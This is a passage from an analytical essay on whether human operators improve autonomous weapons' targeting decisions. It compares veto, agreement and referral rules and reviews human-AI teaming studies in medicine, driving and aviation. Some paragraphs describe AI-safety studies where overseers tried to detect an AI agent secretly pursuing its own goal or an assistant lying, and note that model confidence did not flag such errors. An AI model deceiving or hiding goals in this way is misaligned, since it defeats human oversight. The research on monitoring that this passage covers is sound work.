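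This comparison is stricter than asking whether the operator reduces wrongful strikes, because almost any source of refusals does that. Developers can make this comparison before an army uses the weapon if they have test cases with reliable answers. They run the machine at several thresholds, record the wrongful and lawful strikes it drops at each, and check whether the human's results are better than the machine's at the matching threshold. The comparison is much harder for contextual judgment, because investigators may disagree about the right answer.

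The army can also raise the threshold and keep the operator. How much she adds then depends on whether she catches mistakes that the threshold misses. A blurred image may both lower the machine's score and make her hesitate, so the threshold would already block the strike she would have stopped. But if the machine correctly identifies a truck that the army requisitioned and has since returned, no reasonable threshold will block the strike. An operator who knows the truck was returned can stop it.

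### Error overlap

A second judge of a given accuracy can be very useful or no use at all, depending on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. Take the 1,000 proposed strikes again, where the machine is wrong about 50, and suppose that the operator, judging without seeing its verdict, would be wrong about 200. If her errors are unrelated to the machine's, she is also wrong in 20 percent of those 50 cases, which is ten, and right in the other 40. If both find the same cases difficult, she might share 40 of the mistakes and be right in only ten. In the worst case she shares all 50 and can't correct any of them.

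Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, express this as a formula. Let h be the human's own accuracy, and let E be the share of cases in which both are wrong, minus the share one would expect if their errors were unrelated. The share of cases in which the human is right and the machine wrong is

h(1 − a) − E

With h = 0.8 and a = 0.95, this gives 4 percent when E is zero and 1 percent when E is 0.03, matching the 40 and 10 cases above. Shi and colleagues use "opportunity" for this share, in which the human is right and the machine is wrong, and "risk" for the share in which the machine is right and the human is wrong. Someone who always knew whether to believe the human or the machine would beat the better judge's accuracy by only the smaller of these two shares.

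Real operators can't always tell whether they or the machine is right. If the operator with independent errors substituted her own judgment every time, she would correct 80 percent of the machine's mistakes and overrule 20 percent of its correct decisions. With these rates, the team formula gives 80 percent, which is her own accuracy, so the machine would contribute nothing. To benefit from the 40 cases, she has to recognize when her disagreement with the machine is a good reason to overrule it.

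The most obvious cause of overlap between human and machine errors is shared information. If the operator sees only the picture that the machine has analyzed, both may mistake the same shadow for a rifle. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to measure how much of the outcome is due to the human rather than the machine. Applied to an autonomous weapon that requires some human involvement, the model shows that the human's share is often low, even when she performs major functions. A person who has to decide solely on information from automated functions can't evaluate their output independently. The model assumes that the characteristics of both human and machine are known and stable, and it ignores how the decision unfolds over time. Its exact numbers are therefore a poor guide to combat, but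 the problem of evaluating the machine's output independently doesn't depend on those assumptions.

The machine's verdict can also cause overlap by influencing the human. In Shi and colleagues' tests on text tasks, people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors than unassisted people did. One remedy is to let the operator record her own judgment before she sees the machine's. Another is to show her the evidence without a conclusion, such as the three frames in which people approach the truck. In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), that kind of help made people more accurate when the model was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. The best remedy is a separate source, such as a call to a unit that can see the house from the other side.

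An army could try to replace the human with a second machine that checks the first. This check would also be more useful the less the two machines' errors overlapped. On the tasks that Shi and colleagues used, the errors of two leading language models had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model, so people offered more potential corrections than another model did. Two weapons classifiers trained on similar images might share even more errors, but a radar and a camera might share fewer.

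A team that follows whichever judge is more confident will, in some situations, do worse than its less accurate judge. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for any fixed rule that turns the judges' confidence into a decision, unless the rule in effect always follows the same judge. The result holds even if the judges' confidence is perfectly calibrated, so that a judge who is 90 percent sure is right in 90 percent of such cases.

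Following the more confident judge can fail even when the operator's confidence is accurate overall, because the result depends on which cases each judge gets wrong. Suppose the operator is 90 percent sure in each of 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. The machine disagrees with her in ten cases and is 80 percent sure in each. If those are the ten she gets wrong, following the more confident judge means following her, and all ten decisions are wrong. Her confidence was accurate across the 100 cases, but not for the ten in which the machine disagreed. To find this out, the army needs records of how both did on the same cases.

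The theorem has one exception. One judge can always safely overrule the other when she is completely certain and her certainty is justified. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and the other only stop obvious mistakes. The operator who sees two children climb into the truck has that kind of reason to stop a strike. But people can also feel certain when they are wrong, like the soldiers in Afghanistan who mistook sickles for guns. A narrow veto has the advantage that an operator's mistaken certainty stops a lawful strike rather than causing a wrongful one.

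### Veto, agreement and referral

Three common rules combine the two judgments into one decision. Under a human veto, the machine proposes a strike and the operator may refuse it. Under a rule of agreement, the machine and the operator must separately judge the strike lawful. Under referral, the machine decides the cases in which its confidence is high and sends the others to the operator.

The table applies the rules to the 1,000 proposed strikes. The operator with the veto stops 40 percent of the wrongful strikes and 4 percent of the lawful ones, as before. Under agreement and referral, she judges without seeing the machine's verdict and is right 80 percent of the time. All the numbers are illustrative.

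| Rule | Strikes the human reviews | Wrongful strikes carried out | Lawful strikes lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Human veto | 1,000 | 30 | 38 | 93.2% |
| Agreement, unrelated errors | 1,000 | 10 | 190 | 80.0% |
| Agreement, strong overlap | 1,000 | 40 | 160 | 80.0% |
| Referral, informative score | 100 | 26 | 14 | 96.0% |
| Referral, uninformative score | 100 | 46 | 19 | 93.5% |

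Veto and agreement are logically the same rule, since both the human and the machine must approve a strike, but the human reaches her decision differently. With a veto, she looks for a reason to refuse the machine's proposal, and mostly goes along with it. Under agreement, she has to find the target lawful herself, without a proposal to start from. Agreement protects civilians far better if her errors are unrelated to the machine's, but it also loses a fifth of the lawful strikes. If their errors overlap strongly, most of the added protection disappears and most of the loss remains.

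Campagner and colleagues compare requiring a positive judgment from both the human and the machine with accepting one from either. Requiring both may improve accuracy when what they are looking for is rare, because it reduces false alarms, and accepting either may improve accuracy when it is common. Most vehicles in a village are civilian, which favors requiring both, even if wrongful strikes count no more than missed targets. When a ship is under missile attack, nearly everything flying toward it at high speed is a threat and a missed one may sink it, which favors accepting either.

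Referral takes much less of the human's time. In the table, the machine sends her the 100 strikes with the lowest confidence scores. If the score is informative, these might include 30 of the 50 wrongful strikes. She stops 24 of them and wrongly refuses 14 of the 70 lawful ones. This leaves 26 wrongful strikes, and the team is more accurate than the machine alone. But 20 of the 26 had high confidence scores, so no human reviewed them. If the score carries no information, the 100 cases include only about five wrongful strikes, so she can prevent very few however careful she is.

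Even the favorable result assumes that the human reviewer remains 80 percent accurate on the cases the machine finds hardest. That is generous, because smoke or a bad camera angle can make it harder for her to see too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), referral to non-expert participants raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

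An army could also program the weapon not to attack in any of the 100 uncertain cases. That would leave 20 wrongful strikes and forgo 70 lawful ones. Asking the operator recovers 56 of those lawful strikes but adds six wrongful ones. On these numbers, referral mainly benefits the attacker, and an army that wanted only to protect civilians would program the weapon not to attack in these cases.

### Can a machine know when to ask?

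Referral works only if the machine can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and Sparrow doubts that it could do this for ethical questions. But someone can have good evidence that an answer is unreliable without being able to give a better one. For example, a student who can't solve a problem may notice that two methods give different results. Similarly, a machine can compare the outputs of several models or measure how much a scene differs from its training images. In the language models that Shi and colleagues tested, stated confidence gave some indication of whether an answer was right. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, one model's confidence was higher for the right answer about 73 percent of the time, and another's about 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

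Yet the evidence supports Sparrow on the kind of case he has in mind. Xu and colleagues included tasks in which the model had to detect deception, such as an AI agent secretly working toward a goal of its own. On those tasks, no measure of the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. Recognizing a hidden purpose resembles contextual judgment more than recognizing a vehicle does. These were tests of language models on text, and Xu and colleagues used a small one, GPT-5-mini, so other systems may do better. But an army that wants to rely on referral for contextual judgment would have to show that its weapon's uncertainty predicts mistakes about legal status.

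People can also decide beforehand which cases the weapon must refer to a human. A commander might allow it to attack tanks in open country but require human approval for attacks on any truck, any person or anything within 200 meters of a house. The weapon then needs only perception to follow the rule, and Sparrow's objection doesn't apply, because humans have done the ethical thinking about where the difficult cases are likely to be. The rules can miss difficult cases that nobody foresaw, such as a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. They can also be poor guides to where human judgment helps. Shi and colleagues had a language model assign questions to humans or AI by rules drawn from an earlier study's findings, and on average the result was no better than using either alone.

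A commander can reduce the first of these dangers by defining the categories broadly, but the weapon will then refer more decisions to a human. In a village, it would have to refer almost everything it found, and it would keep few of the military advantages of autonomy.

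## What controlled experiments show about human-AI decisions

Researchers have tested whether people improve on a machine's decisions in many civilian tasks, from diagnosing patients to spotting fake hotel reviews. They compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in decision support and human authorization.

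The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary among participants. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

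Humans with AI did better than humans alone, with an average g of 0.64, or 6.4 points in that example. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, with an average g of −0.23, or 2.3 points. The first number may be too high, because statistical tests suggest that journals were more likely to publish experiments that found a gain over unaided humans. The same tests showed no sign of publication bias in the second number.

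Human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human at the task (−0.54), but they outperformed both when the human was better (+0.46). The overall loss therefore partly reflects researchers' choice of tasks, since the AI was better than the human in 249 of the 370 results.

One group of researchers found that people working with a machine can be either less or more accurate than the machine alone. They tested two tasks with the same interface and pool of participants, and the machine was 73 percent accurate on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and people with the machine 69 percent, which was worse than the machine alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the machine 90 percent. To reach 90 percent, people must have corrected at least 17 of the machine's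 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Higher accuracy alone may explain part of the difference. In 100 cases, the machine makes 27 mistakes. If human and machine errors are unrelated, someone who is right 81 percent of the time would know the correct answer to about 22 of those 27 and could wrongly overrule about 14 of the machine's 73 correct answers. For someone who is right 55 percent of the time, the figures are about 15 and 33. The bird classifiers would therefore have had more chances to correct the machine and fewer to introduce mistakes, even if they were no better at deciding when to trust it.

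### Support for both sides

These results support using AI-assisted humans as the baseline for judging autonomous weapons. Even where the AI was better alone, its advice improved human performance considerably (0.74).

The experiments also support Heller's view that humans can make a good machine worse. When the AI was better at the whole decision, leaving the final word to a human usually reduced accuracy. In targeting, though, the whole decision includes contextual judgment, and the operator may still be better at that than a machine that recognizes trucks better than she does.

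A team can do worse than the better of the human and the AI but still do better than the AI alone. An advocate of full autonomy has to show that the team does worse than the AI alone, and on average the experiments do not show this. Among the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the team did better than the AI alone in 165 and worse in 150. The table gives the average effects for different groups of experiments. "Unclear" means that the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero.

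| Experiments | Team against the better of the two | Team against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | +0.30 (unclear) |
| AI better than the human | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 | +2.20 |
| Tasks with images | +0.07 (unclear) | +0.69 |
| Choices between two options | −0.53 | −0.17 (unclear) |
| Deep-learning models | −0.02 (unclear) | +0.61 |
| Simpler models | −0.59 | −0.32 (unclear) |

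Machine perception mostly uses deep learning on images, and teams clearly beat the AI alone in both the deep-learning studies and the image studies. But whether to attack is a choice between two options, and teams did badly on such choices. Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to separate these influences. The teams' advantage over the AI on images will also probably shrink as models improve. Teams could clearly beat the AI while only matching the better of the person and the AI working alone because people were often still better than the image models of the time.

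The age of the AI systems is a wider problem. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that most of the experiments used fairly simple classifiers and predate today's leading language models. They also note that about 98 percent of the variation in results came from something other than chance differences between samples of participants, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The average effect, measured against the better of the human or AI alone, did rise from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to about zero in those from 2022 and 2023, which might mean that researchers had learned to design better teams.

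### Choosing between human and machine case by case

The fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* found that referral worked with a newer AI. A Google DeepMind system and 475 crowd workers separately judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini wrote. The system was right 87.7 percent of the time, and the workers' majority verdict was right 80.6 percent of the time.

The researchers ran the system 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among its answers as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62 percent or lower, the system was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human raters 71.3 percent. Using the raters' verdict on those sentences and the system's on the rest gave a combined accuracy of 89.3 percent. When the raters could see the search results and quotations that the system had found, but not its verdict, the combined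 accuracy was 91.3 percent.

The team gained because humans decided only the cases in which they were better, and the system's confidence scores were good enough to identify those cases. The meta-analysis might have led one to expect a loss, since the AI was better overall. The gain might be somewhat smaller on new sentences, since the researchers picked the 62 percent cutoff from among the cutoffs that worked best on the sentences they tested.

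Xu and colleagues had much less success when they tried referral on science questions, long documents, factual searches and deception. On 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9 percent, the human majority 49.9 percent and the best referral rule 69.3 percent, or about four more right answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to detect such an effect reliably, so the true gain could be zero or somewhat larger than this. But there was little to gain, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions.

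In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a larger potential gain from combining human and AI judgments. They collected judgments from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 items, most of them related to AI safety, such as whether an AI assistant had lied. Groups of three workers, deciding by the most common answer, were right 62.5 percent of the time, and the language model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time. Only the group was right on 12.7 percent of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 percent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78 percent accuracy.

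None of the referral rules came close to that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-machine pair. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two judges. A few rules helped a little. One that followed whichever side's answers agreed more among themselves beat Sonnet by 0.9 points across all test items.

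The rules failed most often where the model was consistently wrong. In one set of tasks, the model had to decide whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it as unsafe. Sonnet gave the wrong answer all five times on 39 unsafe tasks that the human raters had judged correctly. A rule that relies on the model's confidence has no basis for referring such a task to a human. The same problem arises with the truck that the army has returned to its owner.

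### How advice reduces corrections

Shi and colleagues also measured how two kinds of advice affected raters' ability to correct the model. One showed them up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The other divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers the model was confident about.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5 percent without advice to 61.7 percent with the list of answers and 64.5 percent with the divided questions. But the advice made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. On questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with the list and from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with the divided questions. On questions that the model got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the list and 11.5 points with the divided questions.

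Suppose these rates held for a machine that proposes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them wrongful. An operator who judged the cases without the machine's advice would recognize about 18 of the 50, while one who saw the advice first would recognize about 10. Seeing the advice first would therefore remove almost half the benefit of having an operator to catch wrongful strikes. Her overall accuracy might still look better, because she would also overrule fewer of the 950 correct proposals.

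The robot tasks come closest to testing a human veto. Of the tasks that named specific objects and actions and that Sonnet accepted, the unassisted raters rightly refused 48 unsafe ones and wrongly refused 15 safe ones. Their veto would have stopped about three unsafe tasks for every safe one it blocked. With Gemini, it would have stopped 20 unsafe tasks and blocked 14 safe ones. But advice made people worse at recognizing detailed unsafe plans. They identified 89.7 percent of them without advice, 81.2 percent with the list of answers and 84.9 percent with the divided questions.

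These comparisons don't prove that the advice caused the drop. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted judgments in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to the studies at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The raters may also have found the wrong answers convincing. On two of the question sets, when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 and 16 percent of the time. The answers appeared in random order without the model's ranking, so their order can't explain this.

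Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's own 37.7 percent. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance, on questions it got wrong. In this test, seeing the AI's answers didn't make people correct fewer of its errors, but it led to few or no additional corrections.

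The kind of advice matters. Raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* relied too much on the system when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only the evidence avoided this, but it helped less as raters gained practice. Eventually it didn't help at all, and advice that pushed raters toward a verdict made them less accurate. An army that tested its advice only on new operators could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about experienced ones. In the meta-analysis, showing the machine's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

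### Splitting the decision into parts

In most experiments, the machine and the human each made the whole decision, and the human then chose the final answer. An army could instead leave perception to the machine and contextual judgment to the human. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that humans excel at subtasks that involve "contextual understanding" and AI at repetitive or high-volume ones. That division of work would fit targeting well, but only three of the 106 experiments in her meta-analysis assigned humans and AI separate parts of the work in advance.

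In one of the three experiments, physical therapists reviewed a system's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on the features it had used, and the system then made the assessment. It was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent without the therapists and 75 percent for the therapists alone. In another, people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone. The third tested a form of referral, in which a model classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and left the rest to people. Together they reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the model alone and 67 percent for the people alone. The average effect of the three was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

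Xu and colleagues had an AI split each question into about nine smaller questions, send people about one-fifth of these, the ones it was least sure about, and assemble the final answer. On small sets of questions, this raised accuracy by 10 points for factual searches and 25 points for questions about long texts, but lowered it by almost 42 points for graduate-level science. It had no effect on accuracy in detecting deception, because the AI divided up the wrong problem. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

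Targeting software could fail in the same way. It might split "May we attack this truck?" into questions about the truck's type, position, movement and surroundings, but leave out whether the army is still using it. People would have to write the list of questions themselves, or at least check that it covers everything the law requires. They would also need real questions to answer. When Shi and colleagues used a similar method on questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96 percent of the parts, and people mostly reviewed its work.

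### How far the results apply to targeting

The general patterns could well hold for targeting. People performed better with advice than without it across many kinds of task, and there is no obvious reason it would not help someone looking at drone footage. The gain from adding a human should also depend, in any task, on how well that person judges the cases the machine gets wrong. The loss of corrections is less certain, because the best evidence for it comes from comparisons without documented random assignment, but an army would be unwise to assume that it won't affect its operators.

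The percentages are much less transferable. Shi and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks that were hard for AI and excluded those on which a test model scored 70 percent or more. For example, they dropped a task that involved finding hidden backdoors in computer code, on which the model scored almost 96 percent. Their 12.7 percent therefore does not estimate how often a human could correct a machine in general. If a targeting system were right 95 percent of the time, a human operator could correct it in at most 5 percent of cases.

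The newer studies also used crowd workers, while an army would use trained analysts who know the equipment and the area. Training might make analysts much better at catching mistakes, although the meta-analysis found no significant difference between experts and other participants. However, the studies' main human results combine the answers of several people, and one operator would usually do worse. In the fact-checking study, individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, 5.5 percentage points below the majority verdict.

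Neither the newer studies nor most of the older ones tested people on the kind of live video a drone operator sees. An operator watching the truck may have less time than a crowd worker, and an enemy may be trying to deceive both her and the machine. But she may also be able to call a unit near the village or wait for a better view, whereas most participants had to judge a fixed piece of text.

Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy, which Vaccaro and colleagues recognize is a poor guide when rare errors are very harmful. An army could run a more useful test with recordings of past missions where the correct decision is reliably known. It would randomly assign operators to judge the same cases without AI advice, with it, or with it only after recording their own view, and would count wrongful strikes separately from missed lawful ones.

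## What medicine, driving, aviation and chess show

Doctors and pilots train for years to make their decisions, unlike most crowd workers, and their mistakes can kill. Medicine, aviation, driving and chess offer some evidence of how well people and machines perform alone and together.

### Breast cancer screening

In many European screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, assigned it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

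Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. With AI, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was testing whether AI would raise the rate by 20 percent or more, and the result ruled that out. The radiologists' reading work also fell by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

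The MASAI trial shows that AI-assisted radiologists can outperform unassisted ones. It had no group in which the AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added to the AI's performance.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women for further tests. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the 119 radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it mainly for easy cases, and the researchers corrected for this statistically. The paper's listed affiliations include Vara, the company that makes the software.

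Vara's software tagged mammograms it considered clearly normal and had an alert for those it considered highly suspicious. The alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram unsuspicious. It appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases. As a result, they recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers, which is fewer than three recalls per cancer.

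Radiologists could also overrule the "normal" tag. They recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had this tag and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Considering only recalls and missed cancers, these overrides would be worthwhile if missing a cancer were more than about 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than the control group's, with 15 percent fewer recalls. The software could therefore have handled more than half of all mammograms alone while missing few additional cancers, leaving radiologists to read the rest.

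Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct, because some of those women may develop cancer later. Part of the gain may also be overdiagnosis, since the detection rate for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms and counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The system detected 54.1 percent of them, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. The human reader had no help from AI, so this comparison, like the humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons, leaves out AI-assisted humans.

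### Radiologists who gained nothing from better advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that seeing an AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average at reading chest X-rays, although the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them. The 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of disease in past cases, using the X-ray alone or with the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The clinical history, which the AI never had, brought their estimates 4 percent closer to the right answer.

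The AI's predictions changed the radiologists' estimates considerably. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated it as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30 percent chance of disease. The AI analyzes the same shadow and estimates 35 percent. If she takes this as a second sign of disease, she may raise her estimate to 45 percent, even though she has learned almost nothing new. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20 and 60 percent pushed the radiologists' estimates up on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Assistance therefore helped when the AI was confident that there was no disease, but hurt when the AI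 was uncertain.

Given a random sick patient and a random healthy one, the AI gives the sick one the higher score 85 percent of the time. A perfect combination of the AI's and the radiologist's judgments would do so 88 percent of the time. Since the radiologists fell short of this, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. For one common finding, the AI would decide roughly half the cases even if missing the disease were extremely harmful.

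This supports Heller's warning that people can waste good advice. It also supports keeping a human for cases where she has information the machine lacks. A drone operator who knows that the army has returned the truck to its owner is like the radiologist with the clinical history. But the AI in the experiment was a 2019 classifier, and newer systems may be able to use clinical histories themselves.

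### Doctors with and without language models

In a 2024 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted physicians.

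*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gain. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

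The model alone would still have done better. The study's counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases the model got wrong (34 percent), but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 it got right (10 percent). Because the model was right seven times as often as it was wrong, the physicians would have beaten it only if they had corrected its wrong answers at more than seven times the rate at which they overrode its right ones. The correction rate was only about three times as high.

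Seeing the model's sources did not reliably help the physicians recognize its mistakes. When they thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they found no support, they did so in 2 of 25. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since the researchers did not randomly assign which answers seemed well supported. But sources selected by the model are not an independent check on its answers.

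Language models help doctors most with the diseases they know least about. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose rare diseases with internet search alone or with internet search and a specialized model. The model raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points. This result compares doctors using the model with doctors without it, so it doesn't show whether the model would have done better on its own.

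Language models that do well on written cases may not improve results for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, randomly gave some clinicians a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0 percent of the others. After statistical adjustment the estimate favored the model, but the difference could still be due to chance. Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

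Written cases may also understate what a doctor adds, because she and the model read the same text, whereas in a clinic she can examine the patient and ask questions. Doctors can also catch false statements that a model makes up. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5 percent of the responses of a model called AMIE. The cardiologists who oversaw the model caught most of them, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. The trial did not test the model working alone.

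### Cars that drivers watch and cars that watch drivers

Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. It is the closest thing on the roads to supervised autonomy. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on insurance claims and police-reported crashes of Nissan and BMW cars with such systems. It found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

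In the same year, the US road safety regulator NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. These crashes show that some drivers supervising Autopilot fail to intervene even when they have enough time. The counts don't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they leave out the miles that people drove safely with it.

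Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles, with the human driving and the machine acting only when a collision is imminent. In a 2017 study of police-reported crashes, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that systems that only warn the driver reduced the rate of running into the vehicle ahead by 27 percent, while systems that also brake reduced it by 50 percent. Both detect largely the same dangers, so much of the additional benefit probably comes from braking without waiting for the driver.

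Driverless taxis have an even stronger record. In 2024, researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and from Waymo, which operates the taxis, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving recent car models, which more often have automatic braking and similar aids, they had 86 and 90 percent fewer. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo employees reported 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected from human drivers.

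The comparison with recent models is the closest driving equivalent to comparing an autonomous weapon with an AI-assisted human, and the fully automated car performs much better. Company employees helped to write both papers, but crash reports and insurance claims are harder to interpret favorably than a company's own demonstrations. The human drivers also had only modest assistance. They did not have Waymo's sensors and software to advise them, perhaps because a driver has no time to read advice.

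Waymo's cars also get human help. They drive in areas the company has mapped and tested, and can request guidance from remote staff in confusing situations. They can also usually slow down or stop when it is unclear how to proceed. The equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire, but an army that has sent it to destroy a target may not want it to do that often.

### Aircraft that overrule or direct the pilot

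Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing in F-16s in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot can override it. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving at least ten pilots.

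These saves have no control group, but the cases are unusually clear. In one, a student pilot lost consciousness and his F-16 dived toward the ground while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. A warning alone couldn't have helped him. The system avoids acting early, because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch it off if it kept interfering.

Airliners use a different arrangement to avoid midair collisions. Their collision-avoidance systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots carry out the instruction. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, an air traffic controller told a Russian crew to descend just before their system told them to climb. They followed the controller, while the other crew descended as their own system had instructed, and the collision killed all 71 people on both planes. International rules now require pilots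 to follow the system even if a controller contradicts it.

In those seconds, the controller was a worse source of information than the systems because he didn't know what they had told the crews. Adding human judgment from outside the machine therefore doesn't always help. An operator's correction of a weapon could fail in the same way if her information about the scene is older than the weapon's.

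A machine with a narrow task can still be dangerous if its information is bad. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, faulty readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people. The pilots had evidence that the software was wrong, but they had very little time to understand what it was doing.

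### Why chess no longer supports teaming

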